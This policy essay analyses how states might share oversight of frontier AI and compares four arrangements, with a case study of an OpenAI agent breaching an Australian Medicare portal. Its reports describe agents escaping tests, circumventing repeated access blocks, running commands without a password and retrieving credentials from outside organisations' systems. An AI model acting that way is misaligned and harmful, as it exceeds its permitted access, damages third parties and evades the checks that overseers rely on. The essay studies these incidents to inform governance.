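# Dividing the Oversight of Frontier AI Among States

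## What overseeing frontier AI means and why states would share it

Governments that worry about the most capable AI systems could each oversee the developers in their own countries, or they could share the work. A few major powers might do it together, a joint body might do it for all the governments, or each state might take one part. Governments tried several such arrangements in European security after 1990, including joint peacekeeping and mutual arms inspection, but they have barely begun to try them for AI.

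Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of developing them. Most of the leading developers are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba narrowed the gap during 2026. Security oversight means checking AI development or use that could endanger other states or many people, and restricting it where necessary. Most AI regulation deals with other issues, such as privacy or the labelling of AI-generated images.

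A developer makes a model by training it. Computers process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, until its outputs become useful. The largest Chinese models now have more than two trillion weights. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Deployment is the step after training, when people start to use the model. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

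That last choice matters a great deal to an overseer because weights are a file, unlike chips, which are physical objects housed in large data centres. Once people have downloaded copies of the weights, the original developer has little ability to control or withdraw them, the China technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express.

### What an overseer can do

There are five main tasks:

- Track chips, by recording who buys them and where they end up. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and enforcement is hard. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped to supply restricted chips to China.
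- Inspect data centres, to learn how much compute runs there and what it is doing. Companies and governments will want to keep secrets from the inspectors, which is a problem in its own right.
- Test models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks.
- Receive incident reports from developers when a model does something dangerous or someone misuses it.
- Stop a training run or a release.

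The first four tasks mostly produce information, and only the fifth lets an overseer act on it. In the United States, the fifth is far from becoming law. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists mandatory "kill switches" among the ideas that lawmakers are floating for next year.

### Who oversees frontier AI now

In the United States, the federal government leaves most oversight of frontier AI to the companies. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before public release. On 29 September he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company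 monitors its own models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended access to other computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the whole process.

The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no legal force and sets no penalties for companies that ignore it, that no federal agency supervises compliance, and that nobody has named the auditors or decided what they must test. Trump spoke of "self-policing", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), although the text leaves room for later regulation.

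The Accord's signatories agreed to some dates when they met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. For the first meeting of the board committees, they said only that they "will aim" for that January date.

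US oversight of frontier AI outside the Accord is still changing. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under four senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It has told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Several US states have laws that require incident reports, and Illinois requires safety audits. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps). The bill's subjects include risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). One of its sponsors announced in November that stricter state laws would survive it,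 but she had not released the full text by the end of that month. Democrats will control both chambers from January and Trump will still have the veto, so any prediction of what will pass would be unreliable.

The European Union has legal powers that Washington lacks, but very few staff to use them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. The office also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers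 from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) that had hacked outside organisations during testing. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so specialists doubt that it applies. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the Commission had found no breach at that point and had only asked for information. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read the rules more broadly, saying that they do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Even on this reading, the Commission could step in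 only after a model had escaped. The Act's latest change, a ban from 2 December on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) explains, does not address this question.

China's binding rules apply to services. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services cover companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. These companies may have to complete certain security assessments and filings before launch, and regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. A separate, non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, covers the dangers most relevant to security, including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Zhao points out that the framework gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right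 to follow a model through training, and that a company that only publishes weights may not count as providing a service.

Chinese regulators toughened enforcement during 2026, though mostly on other matters. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this to labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules. Authorities have also started to build a safety benchmark for testing models, which Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, connects with concerns such as data leaks and false outputs.

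China's draft export controls of 16 October come much closer to frontier oversight. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, they would ban the export of AI with powerful cyber abilities, including the ability to escape test environments or copy itself. A frontier model would need an export licence if it had two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 operations to train (the same figure as in the American bill), or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The controls remain a proposal, but a duty to register exports took effect at once, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese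 AI* (2026).

### Why national oversight may fall short

Governments could fix much of this by changing their own laws. American, European and Chinese rules all apply only weakly while a model is still inside the company, which is when this summer's break-ins happened. Because each government could change its own rules, showing that states need one another requires a different argument.

One argument for sharing oversight is that the harm crosses borders. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hardwareluxx reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Punto Informatico lists European, Australian and American sites among the targets of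 escaped agents from various developers, but regulators in Australia have no authority over a test in San Francisco.

The same holds for models from China. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Hackers also attack across borders with ordinary tools, so the number of countries does not show how much the model added. The attacks do show that a victim's government can do little about a model whose weights someone else has published.

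The other argument is that shared oversight could help rival states avoid a race that neither wants. If two states both prefer mutual restraint to an all-out race, but each fears above all being the only one to hold back, each may race because it cannot see what the other's developers are doing. Shared oversight would let each of them check. But if a state would rather race ahead while its rival holds back, information will not be enough, and the arrangement will also need a way to penalize cheating.

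Public statements from Washington and Beijing are unpromising. Business Standard reports that Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that the industry pace its development, along with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. China's Foreign Ministry replied that threat narratives and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. Zhao expects Beijing to judge any such proposal by its competitive consequences as well as its safety benefits. But the two governments' policy is not limited to these statements, since they agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI.

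States and companies do sometimes hold back on their own. After the export proposal, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, and Alibaba kept back the weights of its newest Qwen model. American companies had been restricting access to their most cyber-capable systems for months. Ding and Anderson quote an analyst who thinks that Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. If he is right, that motive limits what other states gain from the restraint, because an export ban stops a dangerous ability from spreading abroad but leaves it in the country that developed it, where foreign governments may fear it just as much.

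How many states would have to take part depends partly on where the compute is. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. He names no source, so the figures are only a rough indication. It is also unclear whether a data centre that an American company runs in another country counts as American, which matters if each state is to inspect its own territory. If the figures are roughly right, the American and Chinese governments could together reach about nine-tenths of the world's AI compute. The EU could reach very little of it, and its leverage comes instead from the size of its market.

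Miailhe wants shared oversight to include checks against covert development, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities and joint monitoring of incidents. He thinks states without frontier developers should pool their resources to gain a role in it.

### The case for national rules and competition

Many people would rather keep oversight national. Their best argument is that nobody yet knows how to regulate frontier AI well. If several governments try different rules, a bad rule does limited damage and the other governments can learn from it. A joint overseer with a single standard would make its mistakes everywhere at once. The states that ran it might also be tempted to write the standard to protect their own companies' lead. Similar suspicions already exist in the United States, where plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits alleging that AI companies coordinated to "pace" development.

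*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, classifies governments by how much direct control the state exerts over AI and how concentrated private power is. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input. The paper predicts tension and a risk of error where a strong state faces a few strong companies, and adds that a small group of companies that watch one another may all pursue the same narrow path. It therefore recommends that the EU move towards moderate state control and a more competitive industry. This analysis counts against giving any one overseer a great deal of power, but not against cooperation, since the paper also recommends that the EU form a common approach with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan.

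But competition makes oversight harder. CERRE concedes that a state has more trouble seeing what companies are doing when power is spread across many of them. And the argument from experiment is strongest when the people who choose a rule also bear its consequences. A government that gets its labelling rules wrong annoys its own citizens, who can complain or vote it out. If it lets a developer test a hacking agent carelessly, the first people affected may live elsewhere. So the case for sharing is much stronger for security oversight than for the rest of AI regulation, and a government could agree to share security oversight while keeping its own rules on nearly everything else.

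## Four ways to divide oversight among states

Governments that agreed to share security oversight would still have to settle who collects the information, who interprets it, and who may order a developer to stop. Territorial division, functional division, reciprocal oversight and pooled oversight differ in whether a government's own inspectors can enter a data centre and whether it must take another government's word for what happens there. Published schemes often start from the purpose of each institution, which leaves both questions open. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, which range from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions and responding to emergencies.

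### The four forms

Under territorial division, each state oversees what happens on its own territory or in a zone assigned to it, much as the NATO-led force in Bosnia worked in military sectors after 1995. The state where the activity takes place gathers the information, judges it by its own rules, and acts through its own regulators and courts. Other states learn only what it passes on. National oversight today works similarly, except that governments have no duty to one another. It would become a division of labour if each government accepted a duty to oversee its own territory on behalf of all. Governments would give up very little under this arrangement, which is its main attraction. But a developer's staff, servers, customers and victims can all be in different countries, so the agreement has to specify which of these locations brings a model under a state's authority.

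Functional division gives different tasks to different states or bodies. One might track chips for everybody, while another tests models and a third receives incident reports. Each gathers and judges the information its task needs. None of them can stop a training run or a release unless the agreement assigns that task, which governments will probably be slowest to hand over.

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment, argues for splitting AI governance by function among several institutions. Almost every state could join a body that studies AI, for example, while a smaller group with the relevant skills handled a harder problem. Work could also start before states had negotiated a treaty. The paper acknowledges that when no institution has authority over the rest, some tasks go undone, others get done twice,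 and a state that dislikes one body can turn to another or set up a rival. For security oversight, undone tasks are a much worse problem than duplicated ones, because a duplicate test only wastes money.

In reciprocal oversight, members inspect one another, as NATO and Warsaw Pact countries agreed in 1990 to do with their tanks and artillery. Each government sends inspectors to the other's sites and reaches its own conclusions, which may well differ. Neither can give orders on the other's territory. A government that finds a violation can complain, withhold something the other side wants, or leave the agreement. Even these limited powers can be enough for rivals that race only because they cannot see each other's work.

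Under pooled oversight, member states give a joint body the staff, access and authority to oversee them all. Its inspectors gather information, its officials or governing board judge it, and the body can act as far as the members have allowed. The voting rule matters a great deal, because under consensus the state whose developer is at fault can block a finding against it. *International AI Institutions* lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the open questions for any new AI body.

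The European Union already does a version of this, since its member states gave the European Commission powers over AI models. But the Commission has no inspectors where American and Chinese companies train those models, so its main threat is to close the European market to them.

### What does not count as dividing oversight

Governments that only exchange information keep the same duties they had before. A hotline between two capitals is useful, but it doesn't require either government to look for anything or give either a right to act on what it hears. One way to tell whether an arrangement goes further is to ask whether a government would break an obligation by keeping quiet about a danger it saw.

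Recognising one another's rules also falls short of functional division. If one state accepts another's safety certificate for a model, the developer avoids paying for a second test and the accepting state stops examining the model. Nobody has taken on extra work for that state's benefit, and the testers may have checked only the risks that worried their own government. The arrangement becomes functional division if the testing state agrees to test on behalf of both, and the other state can see the results and reopen the question of whether the model is safe.

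A sphere of influence can look like territorial division on a map, but in a sphere of influence a major power decides what weaker states may do, with or without their consent. If the United States took charge of AI in the Americas and China took charge of it in Asia, Brazil and Japan would lose authority over their own data centres, and other states would owe them nothing in return. Under territorial division, Brazil and Japan would oversee AI in their own territory and would owe other states honest oversight there.

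Chip export controls are a less extreme case of one state shaping what others can do. *International AI Institutions* treats them as part of a unilateral approach, in which a state makes rules at home and relies on their effects abroad. Such controls may be good policy, but they do not divide oversight among states, because the states that need the chips have not agreed to them.

### Five states and one agent

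Suppose a developer has its head office in state A. It trains and runs a model in a data centre in B, on chips from C, and sells access in D. A customer in D asks the model, working as an agent, to collect some prices. When a login page blocks it, the model breaks into a company's computers in E and damages them. The model had tried similar break-ins during the developer's tests, weeks before release. An overseer therefore had two chances to notice the danger, during those tests and after the attack.

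The five governments start with very different means:

- A can question the managers, demand the test results and give the company orders.
- B can enter the data centre and cut off its electricity.
- C knows who bought the chips and can refuse to sell more.
- D can ban the product.
- E has the damaged computers and their logs.

With a purely territorial division, E will probably see the danger first, because the damage happens there. A would see it earlier only if its law required developers to report bad test results. Once the danger is public, A, B and D can each stop the model in their own way, while E can repair its systems and ask for help. The division is weakest before release, because the regulators in A and B both have a decent excuse not to check the model, which leaves nobody responsible. A's regulator may regard a model in a foreign data centre as B's responsibility. B's regulator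 knows how much power the data centre draws, but may see no reason to read a foreign company's test results.

Now suppose the five states divide the work by function. C tracks chips, B inspects data centres, A tests models and D receives incident reports. A's testers could see the danger first if their tests resemble the situation in which the agent misbehaves. If they miss it, E reports the attack to D, and D has to persuade A to test again while the agent is still on sale. A, B and D keep their national powers to stop the model, but each can wait for another to act first unless the agreement specifies which of them must use those powers.

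Reciprocal oversight would suit A and B, since each has something the other wants to inspect. If B's inspectors happened to visit A's head office in the right weeks, they could read the test results and be the first outsiders to see the danger. B could then shut down the model's data centre, which is on its own soil. If the model ran in A instead, B could only protest. E has no developer or large data centre to offer in exchange, so A has little reason to admit E's inspectors. Since nobody in A or B has a duty to warn E, it may not learn of the danger until its computers break.

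A pooled body with staff inside the company and the data centre could see the bad test results before any government did. If its members had given it enough authority, it could forbid the release and so prevent the attack on E, though it would still need A or B to enforce the order if the company refused. If B stays out, the developer can train there, where the inspectors cannot go. Members may also shrink their own testing teams because they assume the joint body is watching, leaving nobody to catch what it misses.

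C is surprisingly weak here. Refusing to sell chips can slow the next model, but it does not affect an agent already running on chips the developer owns.

### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products and that it did not intend to release. According to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and the model was supposed to use published statistics.

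Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the portal blocked the agent's requests several times and that the agent looked for ways around the blocks (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password, then read non-public files and wrote to the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

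Emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence in Australian time:

- 19 June: the agent enters the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, keeps for security tips from the public.
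- 11 September: the agency notices the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline.
- 19 September: the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice, and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Services Australia then needed five days to close the portal. Good access to OpenAI's leadership evidently did not give the government oversight of the company. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

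In terms of the five-state example, the United States was A, and Australia was both D and E, because OpenAI also sells its products there. But the case went worse than the example, because Australia, where the harm occurred, did not see it at all. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

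Ordinary territorial oversight could do little in this case. The American scheme for examining models before public release is voluntary, and OpenAI did not plan to release this one. Australia could close its own portal once it learned of the break-in, but it is unclear whether Australian law prohibited the break-in itself. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, and that federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press, treats the legal question as unsettled.

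On 10 November the Australian government announced plans to extend its reach through an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly or for refusing independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that officials are also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know of the danger.

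The plan uses Australia's leverage as a market to protect the country from possible harm. That can work on a company that wants Australian customers, but a small country that OpenAI could leave without much loss would have less success. The rules would also have to cover everything the company does, including its internal tests, since no Australian could have bought the model that entered the portal. The details may also be weakened, since the review behind the plan recommends only that government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

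Functional division could have helped most with the 29-day delay. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to establish more facts before telling anyone. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also says that staff saw a technical problem and so wrote to technical people, and that the company was trying to devise a standard for its "voluntary actions". If several states had shared an incident desk, OpenAI would have known where to report and by when. Its staff might also have spotted a pattern, as OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Kwon told the hearing that the company would support mandatory reporting. But the desk could not have received a report until somebody noticed the problem, which took up to 54 days.

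Even within Australia's own government, one agency was told of a case later than another. The AI Safety Institute heard four days after the Signals Directorate did, because the security chief at Services Australia had reasonably concentrated on checking and fixing the flaw. Handovers between five governments would probably take longer, and that may be too slow. Head Topics reports Burke's estimate that the time between someone finding a software flaw and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

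Reciprocal inspection looks like a poor fit for this case. Australia has no leading frontier developer to open to inspection in return. Even if the Americans had let Australian inspectors in, there would have been an enormous quantity of records to search. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day, and using about 7,000 specialised chips, to search some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. A visiting team could have checked whether OpenAI was monitoring its agents properly, which would have been valuable in June, but it probably would not have found this particular run.

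A pooled body with permanent access to the company's monitoring would have had the best chance of an early warning, if the company had had useful monitoring in place. OpenAI says it now watches models in real time during training, and it told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. So a company can detect and report such incidents quickly by itself when it wants to. A pooled body would add someone outside the company who sees the same alerts and can warn the victim without the company's permission.

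It could also check the company's description of events. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. A briefing for the Australian minister repeated this eight days later. But OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), as IT-Online reproduces it, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but the minister's briefing was wrong on a point that matters to anyone securing a server.

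Services Australia had the server's logs but not the agent's records, including its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons through a task. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says these records can help identify why an agent misbehaved, and recommends that developers keep relevant information and give it to investigators on request. None of the four forms guarantees that a victim's government would get this information, so an agreement of any form would have to require it explicitly.

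Albanese described the direct consequences of the breach as minor, and the agent had finished long before anyone outside OpenAI knew about it. The case therefore provides a lot of evidence about noticing and reporting a danger, but almost none about whether any of the four forms could stop a danger in time.

| Form | Main strength | Typical gap | Trust it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial division | Each state can enforce its decisions with powers it already has | Activity that crosses borders, which each state can regard as another's business | That each state will look hard at its own companies and pass on bad news |
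| Functional division | States can specialise, and one body can spot patterns across many countries | Handovers between bodies, and the job of stopping a model if nobody receives it | That the others do their tasks well and share the results quickly |
| Reciprocal oversight | Rivals can check each other's claims for themselves | Events between visits, and harm to states with nothing to offer for inspection | That foreign inspectors will not steal secrets; little faith in the other side's word |
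| Pooled oversight | One body can follow a model from training to harm and act for all members | States outside the membership, deadlock on the board, and dangers that the joint staff miss | That the body will use its power over each member's companies competently and fairly |

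## How few states are enough

In the five-state example, state E suffered the attack but had no developer or data centre to offer other states, so it could not easily join an inspection deal. A small club would leave out states like E on purpose. Its defenders think a handful of governments could agree much sooner than two hundred and could control most of the danger. Political scientists have argued over both claims for decades, mostly about armies and trade.

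### Why numbers matter

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of free riding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Some benefits reach everyone in a group, including those who didn't pay for them, so each member would rather let the others pay. Suppose a benefit is worth V to the whole group and costs C to provide, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. That member will pay the full cost alone if F × V is greater than C.

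Suppose a system for tracking AI chips costs 10 and is worth 100 to all states together. A state that receives a fifth of the value gains 20, so it will build the system even if nobody helps. If twenty states each receive a twentieth, each gains only 5, so none will build it alone, although together they would gain ten times what it costs.

In this example, the size of the largest share determines whether the states get their tracking system. The number of members matters only because shares tend to shrink as a group grows. Two hundred states could still get the system if one of them had a huge stake in it, and the rest would benefit without paying. So Olson's argument strongly supports including the big states, but gives much less reason to exclude the small ones.

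The number of states matters more directly when they agree to hold back. Kenneth Oye, who edited *Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1986), pointed out that extra members make it harder to identify and punish cheaters.

Governments have often got round these problems by letting a few states bargain inside a large organisation. Kahler's *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992) describes how the United States, after 1945, kept the requirements for joining bodies such as the International Monetary Fund low enough for weaker and poorer states to meet. Inside those bodies, the major powers did much of the serious bargaining among themselves.

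Large forums are still slow. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, blames their reliance on consensus for delays and deadlocks such as the failure of the Doha round of trade talks. Many governments insist on them anyway because they do not want a few powerful states to make the critical decisions.

### Concerts, alliances and collective security

Scholars have studied the concert more than any other form of small security club. After the defeat of Napoleon, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to hold regular conferences, which France later joined. According to Jervis's *From Balance to Concert* (1985), these powers did not exploit one another's short-term weaknesses, because each expected the same restraint from the others. They also negotiated jointly with outsiders, so that none of them could make a private deal, and promised not to seek special gains.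 When Britain, France and Russia worked together to force Turkey to grant Greece independence, their treaty ruled out new territory, exclusive influence or special trading advantages for any of the three.

Members of an alliance promise to help one another against an outside state. Under collective security, all members promise to act against any member that attacks another. Members of a concert promise much less. They consult, try to accommodate one another's interests, and decide what to do case by case. Humphreys (2017), in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, adds that they still compete and could go to war with one another. He would call the G7 group of rich democracies a club but not a concert, since he thinks concerts deal mainly with security.

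Real cases don't fit neatly into these categories. Mueller points out in *The Concert of Europe* that the Concert started as an alliance against a French revival. In 1991 Charles and Clifford Kupchan proposed a European security system that combined a concert with collective security. All European states would belong to a broad organisation, and a small group of major powers would steer it. Humphreys lists them among several scholars who wanted to build something like the old Concert after the Cold War.

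Thirty years later, Charles Kupchan and Richard Haass extended the idea to the whole world in *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*, published by Project Syndicate. Its members would be the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and the EU, which together account for about 70% of the world's GDP and military spending. Kupchan and Haass would choose members by power and influence, regardless of their values or type of government, according to a passage that Aspenia Online quotes. Each member would keep senior representatives at a permanent headquarters. The members would only consult, and would leave the UN and other bodies to carry out whatever they agreed.

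There are good reasons to doubt that governments will build this. In *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone*, Patrick calls the plan anachronistic and thinks it could create more problems than it solves. Jervis counts only three concerts in modern history. Each followed a major war against a state that had tried to dominate the others, and only the one after 1815 lasted longer than about a year. Kahler thinks a new concert would need European participation, a settlement in Ukraine and minimal agreement on international norms, and he expects none of this soon.

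But Kahler makes a partial exception for AI. He compares its risks with the risk of nuclear war, which rivals share an interest in avoiding, and thinks informal cooperation may be possible where treaties are not. Jervis describes a similar fear after 1815. Governments believed a revolution in one country could spread to the next, so they largely stopped stirring up revolts against their rivals. Leaders who thought an escaped AI agent could spread in the same way would have a comparable reason for restraint. Jervis did not write about AI, though, and the comparison fails in one important respect, because governments expect enormous gains from AI while kings saw little to gain from a revolution at home.

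Kupchan still favours concerts, and in Georgetown SFS's *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?* he proposes several that would sit above a set of regional orders. He also admits that scholars of diplomacy, including himself, know little about AI.

### Four premises for a small AI club

The argument for giving a few states the oversight of frontier AI has four premises:

- Few states host frontier development.
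- The gravest risks arise there.
- Agreement gets harder with more members.
- Outsiders cannot undo what the members agree.

If all four are true, the host states should make a deal among themselves and leave the others out.

**Few states host frontier development for now.** Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. The supply of chips is just as concentrated, but in different countries. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory used with them. A club that wanted to use chips as leverage would therefore need help from states that host no leading developer.

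Taiwan is one of the most important suppliers, but Beijing regards it as Chinese territory and would not join a group that admitted it as a state. Taiwan would therefore have to take part through its companies or through American pressure.

Data centres in third countries complicate the premise further. OpenAI and its partners announced a very large one in Abu Dhabi in 2025. The American government can give orders to OpenAI, but only the Emirati government can send inspectors into the site without anyone else's permission.

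**The gravest risks arise there.** Whether this is true depends on the risk. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) lists the four dangers for which Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants governments to be able to block a model: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Loss of control and automated research are mostly problems of the most capable models, and the leading American developers ran the tests from which agents escaped this summer. But a criminal needs only a model that is good enough for the crime, and DeepSeek's was good enough for the hackers who used it.

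**Agreement gets harder with more members.** Suppose every member must consent to a rule, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the others. Two members will then agree 81% of the time, five 59%, and twenty only 12%. Agreement is more likely in real negotiations, because governments can trade concessions or pay a reluctant member to agree.

They are also less regular, because some governments are much harder to satisfy than others. The United States and China are the hardest pair to reconcile in any AI club. Reducing a club of twenty to those two by removing the eighteen easier members would save time but would not make the two trust each other. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* points out that they have no shared definition of an incident.

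Some evidence suggests that large groups agree more than one would expect. *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), an essay from Cambridge University's Bennett School, draws on 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies as different as NATO and the African Union. It finds that these bodies are converging on priorities such as accountable algorithms, data protection and help for workers. But those priorities are easy to endorse, because none of them requires a government to let foreigners into a data centre or to stop a training run. We can therefore learn little from this finding about security oversight.

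**Outsiders cannot undo what the members agree.** This is the weakest premise. Members could forbid their own developers to publish the weights of dangerous new models, but someone in an outside state could still build on weights that are already public. The Bennett School essay goes further and argues that capable AI now runs on consumer hardware, so small groups can pose threats that once only a state could. That is an exaggeration for the largest models, because two trillion weights fill about a terabyte of memory even at half a byte each, far more than a home computer has. But plenty of companies and governments could afford machines with enough memory.

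The gap would widen if training a model of a given ability took less compute. If the compute needed halved every year (an assumption chosen only for illustration), a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years, and many more countries could train one. The best models might still be in only a few states, but a model that can help someone make a weapon would still be dangerous after a better one appeared. The gravest risks could then arise in places where no club member has authority.

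Members would have some leverage over outsiders as long as large training runs need advanced chips, though the allegations about Megaspeed, the data-centre company in Singapore, suggest that outsiders may be able to get around it. Schoemaker, who directs a digital governance research group in Geneva, leaves open whether the leading developers will keep their advantage or lose it to cheaper open models and spreading expertise. The case for a small club depends heavily on the answer, because outsiders can do little for a long time if the advantage lasts, but the club can only delay them if it doesn't.

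Governments faced a version of this problem when they tried to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals that damage it, but by 1989 only fourteen developing countries had joined, according to a negotiator's account cited by Kahler. The others could have kept using the chemicals that members were giving up. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined soon afterwards. An AI club would have to offer more, because a country that gives up training powerful models has no equally good substitute.

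### Two, five or twenty members

This example uses Nicolas Miailhe's rough shares of AI compute to show what a club gains and loses as it grows. The EU, with about 5% of compute, counts as one member. Each of a club's n members has n−1 partners, but n(n−1) counts every pair twice, so the club contains n(n−1)/2 pairs.

| Club | Share of AI compute | Pairs of members |
|---|---|---|
| Two: the United States and China | About 90% | 1 |
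| Five: those two, the EU and two others | 95% to 100% | 10 |
| Twenty: those five and fifteen others | 95% to 100% | 190 |

Going from two members to five adds between five and ten percentage points of compute and nine pairs of members. Going from five to twenty adds at most five points and 180 pairs. On these numbers alone, a club of twenty looks like a very poor choice.

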